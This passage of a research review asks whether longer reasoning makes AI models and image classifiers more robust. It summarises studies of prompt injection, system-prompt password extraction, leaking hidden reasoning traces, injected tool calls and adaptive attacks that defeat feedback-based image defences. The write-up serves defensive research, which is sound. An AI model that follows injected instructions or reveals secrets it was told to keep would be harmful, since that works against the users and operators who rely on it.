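Zaremba and colleagues judged models by their final answers. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the attacker can also read the reasoning trace. This is a realistic concern because anyone who runs an open model can read its trace.

They tested 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, including several from Alibaba's Qwen series and others derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used budget forcing to set the length of the traces, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

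There were three main tests:

- **Injected instructions.** The model had to carry out a task on a passage of text that also contained an unrelated request. In one example, the task was to explain an American law on corporate accounting, and the passage ended by asking what books are mainly made of. The prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the passage. There were 500 prompts.
- **Secrets.** The model's instructions contained a password, and a user tried to make the model reveal it. There were 570 attempts.
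- **Harmful requests.** The model received 450 requests that it ought to refuse, without any added rules. Another language model judged whether it had refused.

Wu and colleagues scored each test twice, first on the final answer alone and then on the trace alone. Resistance is the share of cases in which the attack failed. The table gives the examples they report of how resistance changed as the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

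| Test | Resistance judged by the answer | Resistance judged by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | QwQ-32B: rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: fell from about 90% to under 20% |
| Secrets | QwQ-32B: rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: stayed around 70% | Models in general: fell by 20–40% |

These fairly small open models behaved much like o1 when judged by their answers. More reasoning helped when the prompt stated a clear rule, but did little for harmful requests, where the rules were less definite. This usefully supports Zaremba and colleagues' results, because Wu and colleagues used models that anyone can test and controlled how long they reasoned with a published method.

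Resistance measured from the traces instead fell on all three tests as the models reasoned for longer. Wu and colleagues call this an "inverse scaling law", but its meaning depends on what they counted as a failure.

For injected instructions, they checked whether the trace contained the answer to the unwanted request, which in the example above is "paper". A model might write that the passage asks what books are made of, that the answer would be paper, and that it should ignore the question. It has handled the attack well, but it would fail the test because the word is in its trace. The o1 trace in which the model considered and rejected the planted answer, 42, would presumably fail too. A 100-token trace has little room to mention the unwanted answer, which may be why R1-Qwen-14B scored so well at the smallest budget.

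### The risk in each extra token

Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect traces to become riskier as they grow. Suppose that each new token has a probability p of being harmful, for example because it reveals a password, given that no earlier token was. The probability that the first token is harmless is 1 − p. The probability that the first two are both harmless is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for L tokens it is (1 − p)^L. The probability that at least one token is harmful is therefore

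1 − (1 − p)^L

If the risk p is 0.0001 for each token, this comes to about 1 per cent for a trace of 100 tokens, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 80 per cent for 16,000.

Whatever the risk per token, lengthening a trace can't lower the chance that it contains the password, because added text can't remove a password that is already there. How fast the chance rises depends on the risk per token. The formula assumes that this risk is the same for every token, or at least never falls below p, but there are good reasons to doubt that. A model may be most likely to repeat a password near the start, while it restates its instructions, and much less likely to do so after it has decided to refuse.

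Suppose instead that the risk per token starts at one in 10,000 and halves every 1,000 tokens. The total probability then never exceeds about 13 per cent, however long the trace. Nearly all the risk is in the first few thousand tokens, so cutting the trace from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 would make almost no difference.

A constant risk per token also fits the results for R1-Qwen-14B poorly. If 90 per cent of traces are clean after 100 tokens, a constant risk implies that about 35 per cent are clean after 1,000 and practically none after 16,000. Wu and colleagues report only that the final figure was below 20 per cent, but if it was close to 20, the average risk per token must have fallen considerably. Prompts probably differ as well, with some producing the unwanted word almost at once and others never producing it.

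### When a bad trace does harm

A trace can contain something bad while the final answer is fine. The results of von Recum and colleagues show this, and *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly after researchers insert errors into their traces. The reverse also happens. In one attack on o1's internal representations, the model reasoned soundly but then gave the attacker's answer, 42. Scoring the trace is therefore a poor substitute for scoring the answer.

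Wu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a bad trace matters by itself depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who injects an instruction into a web page usually wants to change the model's final answer or action. If the model considers the instruction and rejects it, the attacker has gained nothing, so the steepest decline in the table, which is for this kind of attack, is the least worrying. But an attacker who wants a password or dangerous information has succeeded as soon as it appears in a trace they can read, even if the model then decides not to share it.

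Some models can also act before they finish reasoning, by calling tools that search the web or send messages, for instance. If an injected instruction leads to such a call, further reasoning may reveal the mistake, but it can't take back a message the model has already sent.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 examples in which injected text tried to trigger a particular tool. As the budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the resistance of one model, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 100 per cent to about 87 per cent. This is more worrying than the trace results for ordinary injections, because the trace now contains an action and not just a mention. But the models had no real tools. They had to write their calls in a special format, and a model with only 100 tokens may not have had room to write one. The experiment needs repeating on models trained to use tools, and it should count how many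 calls a real system would have carried out.

### Hidden traces, limits and alarms

The simplest reply to Wu and colleagues is to hide the reasoning trace, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly do. An attacker who sees only the answer can't read a password that appears only in the trace. Hiding the trace doesn't stop a harmful tool call, though, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants extracted hidden traces at least ten times from each of two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That success rate may be low, but an attacker who wants one particular secret may need to succeed only once.

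Hiding reasoning traces also makes slowdown attacks harder to notice. Kumar and colleagues point out that a customer who sees a normal answer but not the reasoning is unlikely to discover that the model spent most of its effort on a problem the customer didn't ask about.

A limit on length restricts how much computing time an attacker can waste. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, reducing the limit from about 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the hostile requests' share of computing time from 64.3 to 27.4 per cent. The limit would also cut off long answers to honest users' difficult questions. If longer reasoning helps the model apply its rules or recover from a bad step, a tight limit could also make it easier to mislead, and developers may have to weigh that risk against the money saved.

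Alarms are more promising for reasoning traces that are too short than for those that are too long. Zaremba and colleagues suggest flagging unusually short reasoning, which would expose many "think less" attacks. The system could then run the request again at a higher reasoning level. Long traces are harder to judge because difficult questions produce them too. Liu and colleagues combined detectors that examined the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the response, but these caught only 1.6 per cent of their attacks. The same detectors caught every instance of two older attacks, one using nonsensical prompts and the other very long ones.

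Kumar and colleagues had similar trouble protecting models from side problems hidden in retrieved text. Three commercial or open-source detectors of malicious prompts flagged none of them, presumably because a puzzle isn't harmful in itself. When another language model paraphrased the text first, most of the extra reasoning disappeared, but accuracy was 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without an attack or defence.

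They suggest two further defences. The provider can monitor the trace for work unrelated to the user's question, even if the user can't see the trace. It can also set the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside material, so that a simple question would get a small budget whatever the web page contained. Setting the budget this way could limit the damage from a problem planted in the page, but not from a user who writes a question that needs long reasoning.

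## What extra time can correct: random error and systematic bias

Extra processing time corrects some errors and strengthens others. Random error varies from one sample of the evidence to the next, so it tends to cancel out as samples accumulate. Systematic bias pushes every sample in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. An attacker who adds a fixed pattern to a picture, or plants an instruction in a web page, is usually trying to create a bias. Whether more time helps then depends on how large the bias is compared with the evidence for the correct answer, and on whether later processing does anything besides accumulate more samples with the same bias.

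### Adding up noisy evidence

*The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) gives the example of a driver approaching a traffic light in fog. It is hard to see whether the light is red or green, so the driver may take longer to decide than on a clear day and may still get it wrong. Laboratory experiments often use a field of moving dots instead. Some dots drift in one direction while the others move at random, and the observer reports the shared direction.

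When monkeys do this task, neurons in the motion areas of the visual cortex give a noisy reading of the dots at each moment. Activity builds up gradually in neurons of the lateral intraparietal area, which helps control eye movements. The monkey responds when that activity reaches about the same level, whether the dots are easy or hard to judge.

The drift-diffusion model describes such a decision as a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the right answer raises the total and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. The observer chooses the right answer if the total reaches an upper threshold, +a, and the wrong one if it reaches a lower threshold, −a. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give a formula for the error rate, which implies that the probability of a right answer is

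1 / (1 + exp(−2μa/σ²))

Here μ is the drift, the average amount the evidence moves the total towards the right answer in one unit of time. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the random fluctuations over the same unit, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

If μ is 1 and σ is 3, raising the threshold from 9 to 18 increases accuracy from 88 to 98 per cent and lengthens the average decision from about 7 to about 17 units of time. Bogacz and colleagues explain that the extra time improves accuracy by averaging out uncorrelated noise. They also show that, for steady evidence of this kind, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in a shorter average time.

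*Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* reports that the basic model doesn't fit the decisions of either humans or rats. Researchers usually improve the fit by letting the drift or the starting point vary from one trial to the next.

### What an attack does to the total

The effect of an attack is easiest to see if the observer takes a fixed number of samples and then chooses whichever answer the total favours. Suppose each sample favours the right answer by 1 on average, with noise of standard deviation 3. After n samples, the total averages n, and its noise has a standard deviation of 3 × √n. The evidence therefore grows faster than the noise, and accuracy rises from 63 per cent after one sample to 99.96 per cent after 100.

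If an attack shifts every sample by −1.5, the average sample favours the wrong answer by 0.5. Accuracy is then 43 per cent after one sample and 5 per cent after 100. The noise still cancels out, but the shift remains, so more time makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

Smaller shifts have a different effect:

| Attacker's shift to each sample | Accuracy after 1 sample | After 100 samples | After 10,000 samples |
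|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 99.96% | almost 100% |
| −0.5 | 57% | 95% | almost 100% |
| −0.9 | 51% | 63% | 99.96% |
| −1.1 | 49% | 37% | 0.04% |
| −1.5 | 43% | 5% | almost 0% |

Extra time can overcome a bias that is weaker than the honest evidence, but it may take a lot. If the honest evidence has a drift of 1, a shift of −0.9 leaves a tenth of that drift, and the observer needs 100 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. If the shift goes beyond −1, the drift points toward the attacker's answer, and extra samples make the observer more likely to choose it.

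Proponents and sceptics could therefore both be right about the same system. If researchers test only attacks below the crossover, they will find that longer processing always helps, but a slightly stronger attack could reverse the result.

You can't tell from the observer's certainty which side of the crossover an attack is on. In the drift-diffusion model, an average drift of −1 produces decisions exactly as fast as a drift of +1, but it swaps the proportions of right and wrong answers.

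An attack might also mislead only the first stage of processing. Suppose it lowers the total by 5 at the start but doesn't change the later samples. Accuracy is then 9 per cent after one sample but 99.9 per cent after 100. Proponents think roughly this happens when an adversarial picture fools the first sweep through the visual cortex. That would fit Elsayed and colleagues' finding that the attacker's influence was significant only in fast responses. But if the picture also misleads each later round of processing, it acts more like a shift to every sample.

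### Looking again at an unchanging picture

The samples in these calculations are independent, whereas a second look at a photograph shows the same pixels. Quax and van Gerven (2018), in *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, tested how much this matters. They trained small recurrent networks to recognise handwritten digits with up to 97 per cent of the pixels replaced by random values. They either drew new random values at every time step or showed the network the same noisy picture each time.

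Networks with more time steps were considerably more accurate when the noise changed between steps, especially on the noisiest digits, but no more accurate when the noise stayed the same. The researchers drew the fixed noise at random, but it then biased every step in the same way. An adversarial pattern also stays the same at every step, and the attacker has chosen it to favour a wrong answer.

People take longer over pictures with unchanging noise. Quax and van Gerven suggest this may be because the nervous system adds its own noise, which varies from moment to moment even when the picture doesn't. Looking longer could average out this internal noise, but the attacker's pattern would remain.

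Their result may not apply to networks that are more like the visual cortex. They cite studies in which convolutional recurrent networks, whose units each respond to a small patch of the picture, improved with more steps even when the noise in the picture didn't change. The extra steps may let such a network combine information from several patches. The network would then be extracting more information from the same picture, which averaging can't do.

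A model can also extract more from an unchanging input by reasoning in writing. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave language models a table of experimental trials and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. In the hardest version, the outcome depended on whether the two variables had the same value, so neither was informative alone. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed nearly perfect. DeepSeek-V3, which can write out its steps but isn't a dedicated reasoning model, became less accurate on the hardest version as the number of variables grew. When V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy soon approached chance or zero.

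The table did not change while the models wrote out their steps, so the gain came from calculation. Even when a model's direct answers to such a problem are consistently wrong, extra time can correct them if the input contains enough information and the model carries out the right steps. Reasoning can therefore sometimes correct systematic bias, whereas averaging reduces only random error.

### Noise within human judgement

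Some of the noise in human decisions arises while people combine the evidence, after they have seen it clearly. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues showed volunteers sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns at about three per second. The volunteers treated the patterns as cards and judged which of two or three decks each sequence came from. Each deck favoured a certain stripe angle, but the decks' angles overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence.

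Volunteers became more accurate as they saw more cards but remained well below the best possible accuracy. They could have misjudged the angles, combined the cards badly, or pressed the wrong button after reaching the right conclusion. These mistakes affect choices differently: errors in the final response, for example, shouldn't accumulate as a sequence gets longer. Drugowitsch and colleagues used such differences to attribute about 90 per cent of the excess variability in choices to how people combined the cards.

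The researchers then repeated every sequence later in the experiment without telling the volunteers. Someone with a fixed bias should give the same answer both times, whereas random error should often produce different answers. About two thirds of the shortfall was random and one third systematic. In the task with two decks, volunteers lost about 29 per cent of the information in each card to random error.

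More cards can make up for this random loss, so an attacker would do better to exploit systematic errors. For instance, volunteers gave too much weight to recent cards, and an attacker who controlled the order could put the misleading ones last.

The balance also depends on how long people can look. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* applied a similar analysis to a visual search task. Imprecise computation accounted for an estimated 92.6 per cent of the loss in performance when viewing time was unlimited, but about a third when people had only 67 milliseconds to take in four items, probably because their view of the items was much noisier. A longer look seems to remove mostly this sensory noise and leave the errors people make in using what they saw.

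Some researchers expect bias to matter more than Drugowitsch and colleagues found. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that in complex tasks, most variability in behaviour comes from wrong assumptions and approximations. It gives the example of a politician who receives weekly approval ratings from two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and another that asks 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll nine times the weight. A politician who assumes the polls are the same size will weight them equally, and the estimate will swing more from week to week. The swings look like random error, but they come partly from applying the wrong rule to changing data.

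Thinking for longer about this week's two figures wouldn't help the politician, because the same rule would give the same estimate, but finding out how many people each company asked would help. Systematic error made up a third of the error in the card task, which was simple enough for people to learn its structure fairly well, so the share may be higher for harder problems such as recognising objects.

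### Votes that share their mistakes

A language model can also use extra time to answer the same question repeatedly and choose the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each independent attempt. The most common answer from 101 attempts will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If an attack lowers the chance on each attempt to 40 per cent, the most common answer will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

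When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most attempts are wrong. If 30 per cent of a model's answers are correct and the rest are scattered among many different mistakes, the correct answer still wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason voting works. It reports that voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. An attacker who gets the model to favour one wrong answer removes this advantage, because the mistakes no longer split the vote.

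The gains also shrink when attempts tend to fail on the same questions. Two models might each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly. One has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right, so voting raises its accuracy to 98 per cent. The other always gets the same 60 questions in 100 right and the other 40 wrong, so voting leaves its accuracy at 60 per cent however many attempts it makes.

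Real models fall between these extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes that N attempts are worth as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes and 101 attempts are worth only about 3.3. More attempts can never bring the figure above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. At 60 per cent accuracy per attempt, three independent votes give a correct majority only 65 per cent of the time.

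Reasoning appears to make a model's remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, which kept each model's parameters the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 49 per cent of the time when the larger model reasoned and 30 per cent when it didn't. Reasoning raised this figure for both model sizes on all five sets of problems.

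One explanation for the increase is that reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves only those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by comparing only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

Reasoning still helped overall. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but the remaining errors were more consistent and harder to remove by voting. These tests didn't involve attacks on the models. They also compared only reasoning on with reasoning off, so they don't show how agreement among wrong answers changes as reasoning gets longer.

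### Repairing and spoiling an answer

Each step in a reasoning trace starts from what the model has already written, so the steps aren't independent votes. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of step-by-step revision, in which each step turns a wrong answer right with probability f and a right answer wrong with probability g.

If A is the share of answers that are currently right, the next step spoils a share A × g and repairs a share (1 − A) × f. Accuracy stops changing when these are equal, which happens when

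A = f / (f + g)

Suppose each extra step corrects a wrong answer with probability f = 0.30 and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability g = 0.05. If the first answer is right 60 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 69 per cent after one step and 83 per cent after five, and eventually settles at 86 per cent. If the two probabilities are swapped, accuracy falls to 44 per cent after one step and 20 per cent after five, and eventually settles at 14 per cent.

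The quality of the first answer doesn't affect accuracy in the long run, but it does determine whether revision is worthwhile. If a model's first answers are right 95 per cent of the time, continued revision with f at 0.30 and g at 0.05 would gradually lower its accuracy to 86 per cent.

Some attacks on reasoning models can be understood as attempts to change f or g. When von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps into traces, most models recovered, which suggests a high f for errors of that kind. The confident rewording that reduced the models' doubts probably lowered f. Li and colleagues' challenges to correct answers tested only g.

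Wang and colleagues describe the model as a deliberate simplification. It assumes that the chances of repair and spoiling depend only on whether the current answer is right. A real reasoning model might become harder to mislead after checking an answer carefully, or less likely to detect an error after building several more steps on it.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which language models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, models had to say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange had, but the prompt also included irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. According to the researchers, models often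 considered the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

Researchers also wrote questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, there was a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in a room of n people shared a birthday, and the model had to give the number of rooms. The answer is one. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distracting text, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. The error came from misreading the question, and the models' reasoning then built on that misreading.

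In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, which sounded relevant but predicted grades less well.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In some tests, they asked models for more or less reasoning. In others, they had each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter traces with its longer ones. The second method often showed larger declines in accuracy, but a trace may be long because the model has already gone wrong. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70 per cent on its shortest traces to 30 per cent on its longest, yet it showed no such decline when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Claude Opus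 4 declined on the counting task under both methods, which is better evidence that the additional reasoning caused the decline.

The researchers found no such declines on several standard arithmetic tests, and o3 improved with more reasoning in one version of the counting task that used pieces of computer code as distractors. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the requested reasoning increased. The distractors were ordinary irrelevant text, so an attacker who searched for the most misleading text might cause larger declines. Newer models may handle the same questions better than these, which date from 2025.

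Training can reverse the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning sharply reduced an untrained model's accuracy on questions about sound. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5 per cent. A version that also penalised wasteful reasoning reached 77.1 per cent with reasoning traces of only 35 to 40 tokens. In the revision model, such training might raise f, lower g, or teach the audio model to stop before it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

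### How time could overcome a bias

Extra time can correct a strong bias if it brings in evidence that the attacker hasn't influenced. In the grade task, Gema and colleagues gave the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their real grades. The models then made better predictions and relied more on study hours, even when they reasoned for a long time.

The same thing happens in the numerical example. After 100 samples with a shift of −1.5, accuracy is 5 per cent. If the observer then takes 100 more samples without the shift, accuracy recovers to 88 per cent. But an observer who stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold may choose the wrong answer before the better evidence arrives. Rereading the attacker's web page wouldn't produce this recovery either, since it supplies the same misleading text.

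A separate check can also help if it makes different mistakes from the system it is checking. Suppose each revision has a 0.05 chance of repairing a wrong answer (f) and a 0.30 chance of spoiling a right one (g), so long-run accuracy is 14 per cent. A check that blocks nine tenths of the spoiling changes and allows every repair would lower g to 0.03 and raise long-run accuracy to about 62 per cent. But an attack that also fools the check may cause it to approve bad changes and block repairs.

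Getting different mistakes from the same model is difficult. *Model Capability Dominates* tried to make the errors in a vote less correlated by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the answer, but concluded that this doesn't work. A calculator, or a source that the attacker can't edit, is more likely to fail in different ways from the model.

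Finally, an observer can give less weight to evidence from a source that may be tainted. Suppose each round supplies one honest sample, averaging +1, and one sample from a source the attacker controls, averaging −2, both with noise of standard deviation 3. If the observer weights them equally, accuracy after 100 rounds is about 1 per cent. Ignoring the attacker's source raises it to 99.96 per cent, and giving that source a quarter of the normal weight raises it to 95 per cent. Extra rounds improve accuracy as long as the attacker's source gets less than half the weight of the honest one, even if the observer can't identify the lie.

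A reasoning model does something similar when it ignores an instruction because it came from a web page. This is harder with an adversarial picture, because the attacker's pattern and the panda share the same pixels. With no separate source to distrust, the viewer would need some other way to tell which features are misleading.

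## Whether image classifiers with feedback resist attackers who adapt

If feedback protects people from adversarial pictures, adding it to an image classifier should make the classifier harder to fool. Classifiers are easier to test than human vision because an attacker can have the network's parameters. Networks with feedback were harder to fool than ordinary ones in the experiments that introduced them. But when researchers designed stronger attacks against other defences that compute in loops, those defences usually lost most of their reported advantage.

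### Classifying a picture and regenerating its features

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) introduced a classifier called CNN-F, based on the hypothesis that the brain checks its interpretation of a scene against an internal model of how things look. CNN-F searches for a label and a set of visual features that are consistent with each other.

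Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a shirt so that a classifier sees a coat. CNN-F processes it as follows:

1. The first few layers turn the picture into a set of features, h, such as edges and textures.
2. The remaining layers score every possible label. The network also records which units were active and where in the picture they responded most strongly.
3. A feedback pathway runs through the layers in reverse. From the scores and the record, it generates the features, g, that the network would expect to find.
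4. The network moves its features part of the way towards the expected ones, so that h becomes h + η(g − h). The step size, η, is between 0 and 1.
5. The remaining layers classify the adjusted features, and the network returns to step 3.

In principle this continues until the label and the features agree, though in the experiments it ran for a fixed number of iterations. The main experiments used an η of 0.1, so after two iterations 81 per cent of h (0.9 × 0.9) still comes from the original features, and most of the attacker's influence on them remains. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If "coat" scores highest at first, the feedback generates partly coat-like features, and the network may settle on a consistent but wrong interpretation.

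Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, without any attacked pictures. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of step-by-step search within ε that Elsayed and colleagues used. Networks trained with more iterations resisted the attack better. One trained with five iterations also corrected some of its early mistakes as it kept processing.

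However, these attacks targeted the network's answer after its first pass. The later processing may have resisted them only because nobody targeted it, just as people may resist patterns made for feedforward networks only because nobody designed those patterns to fool people.

They then combined CNN-F with adversarial training and ran separate attacks on the first pass and on the answer after the whole loop. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with two iterations and an ε of 8. One version of CNN-F used its final answer and another averaged its answers over all iterations. The SPSA attack estimates the best direction by making random changes and observing the output.

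| Attack | No feedback | CNN-F, final answer | CNN-F, averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD, whole loop | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA, whole loop | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |

Feedback raised accuracy by between 6 and 7 percentage points against the most successful attack in each column. On Fashion-MNIST, with one iteration and an ε of about 26, the same comparison gives a gain of at most 2.5 points. Feedback may not be the only cause of these gains. Unlike standard adversarial training, CNN-F's training also rewarded correct answers on clean pictures and taught the network to regenerate clean features from attacked pictures.

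### Adding predictions to a trained network

Predictive coding is a theory of the cortex in which each area predicts the activity of the area below it and uses the errors to correct itself. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added this process to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two feedforward classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained only the new feedback connections, to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. The training used no pictures altered to fool a classifier.

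The network first processes a picture in the ordinary way. At each later step, every layer updates its activity, e, by the rule

new e = βF + λB + (1 − β − λ)e − αG

The terms have the following meanings:

- F is the feedforward signal, which the layer computes from the current activity of the layer below.
- B is the feedback signal, the prediction that the layer above makes of this layer's activity.
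- The e on the right is the layer's activity before the update, which gives it some memory.
- G measures how the layer's own error in predicting the layer below would change if each of its units became slightly more active. Subtracting a little of G moves the layer towards activity that predicts better.

The strengths of the feedforward, feedback and error signals were initially β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. If a unit with an activity of 0.8 receives a feedforward signal of 1.0, a feedback prediction of 0.4 and an error signal of 2, its new activity is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.90. Most of this comes from the feedforward signal, and because the picture doesn't change, the attacker's pattern enters through that signal at every step.

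Before the first update, the network gives the same answers as the original classifier, so any later difference must come from the loop. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one for CNN-F. Choksi and colleagues report the following accuracy on ImageNet pictures with random noise, before any updates and after 15.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after |
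|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.50 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.00 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

The loop helped both networks under heavy noise but slightly harmed EfficientNetB0 when there was little or none.

To test deliberate attacks, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 pictures that each network classified correctly at every step, and tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer. On average, attacks succeeded less often as the number of steps increased, with some reversals. The benefit was small, because an attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation to succeed. The researchers say the networks remain far from the best defences, partly because they did not use adversarial training. The feedback loop also helped EfficientNetB0 resist an attack that needs no gradients, tested on 100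 pictures, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

### A predictive-coding network that cleans the picture

Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, placed a separate predictive-coding network in front of an unchanged classifier. This network first settles while the attacked picture is held fixed. It then continues to settle while also altering the picture to reduce the sum of its squared prediction errors, which the researchers call its energy. The classifier receives the altered picture.

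The defence worked well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that produces a chosen wrong answer. On CIFAR-10 pictures that the predictive-coding network could itself classify, a convolutional classifier misclassified 99.96 per cent of the attacked pictures without the defence and 17.5 per cent with it. Against three other attacks, including PGD, the average error rate fell only from 76.1 to 53.2 per cent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 74.0 to 11.6 per cent against Carlini–Wagner and from an average of 22.4 to 16.5 per cent against the other three.

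Ganjidoost and Orchard call the defence ineffective against the three other attacks and say the reason needs more study. One likely reason is that an attack that changes the picture as little as possible leaves it just on the wrong side of the boundary between two answers, so a small adjustment can bring it back. Attacks that make the largest change allowed may push the picture further across.

They built every attack against the classifier alone, so none was adaptive. Their explanation of the defence suggests how an adaptive attack could work. The picture moves towards the nearest of the energy's many low points, so if an attacker moved a digit close enough to the wrong low point, the loop would strengthen the error, as in Tang and colleagues' attractor model.

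### Why a loop can defeat a weak attack

Attacks such as PGD follow a gradient, a list of how much the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. When a network processes a picture in a loop, the attacker must trace each pixel's effect through every iteration, and the effects multiply. If each iteration halves a pixel's measured effect, 20 iterations reduce it to about a millionth, which may be too small to compute reliably. If the effect instead grows by half each time, it ends up more than 3,000 times larger, and the attack may take badly wrong steps.

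In either case, the attack can fail to find a small perturbation that fools the network, even though one exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this problem. Long chains of computation make gradients vanish or explode. Operations such as rounding have no useful gradient. Randomness makes the gradient differ from one run to the next. The paper examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on one or more of these effects. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. An adversarially trained feedforward network, which didn't rely on these effects, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8.

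One of their methods attacks a defence that cleans a picture before classifying it. The attacker runs the whole defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it's usually good enough to follow over many steps because the cleaned picture closely resembles the original.

Repeating a step in a defence can mislead people who test it. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined a defence that compresses a picture as a JPEG file 50 times before classifying it. When the attack also worked through all 50 compressions, accuracy was 67.9 per cent, barely below the 69.9 per cent for clean pictures. An attack that worked through fewer compressions had more useful gradients and reduced accuracy to about the level of a defence that compresses the picture once. The other 49 compressions had mostly protected the network from the attack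 that worked through all 50.

Huang and colleagues' results for CNN-F show similar warning signs. PGD lowered accuracy less when it targeted the whole loop than when it targeted the first pass. A good attack on the loop should do at least as well, because it targets the network's final answer. The averaging version kept 55.0 per cent accuracy when PGD targeted the loop and 48.7 per cent when it targeted the first pass. For a version that regenerated features from an earlier layer, the figures were 67.4 and 45.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on the loop is weaker, because the loop makes the network deeper and some of its operations have no exact gradient.

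Results from SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, suggest the same thing. Against the network without feedback, SPSA was much weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy 24 percentage points higher. Against the version of CNN-F that used its final answer, SPSA through the whole loop was almost as effective as PGD. Under SPSA, CNN-F was also less accurate than the network without feedback, at 51.5 against 66.6 per cent. The most likely explanation is that PGD performed poorly against the loop. If so, a better gradient attack might remove some or all of CNN-F's advantage.

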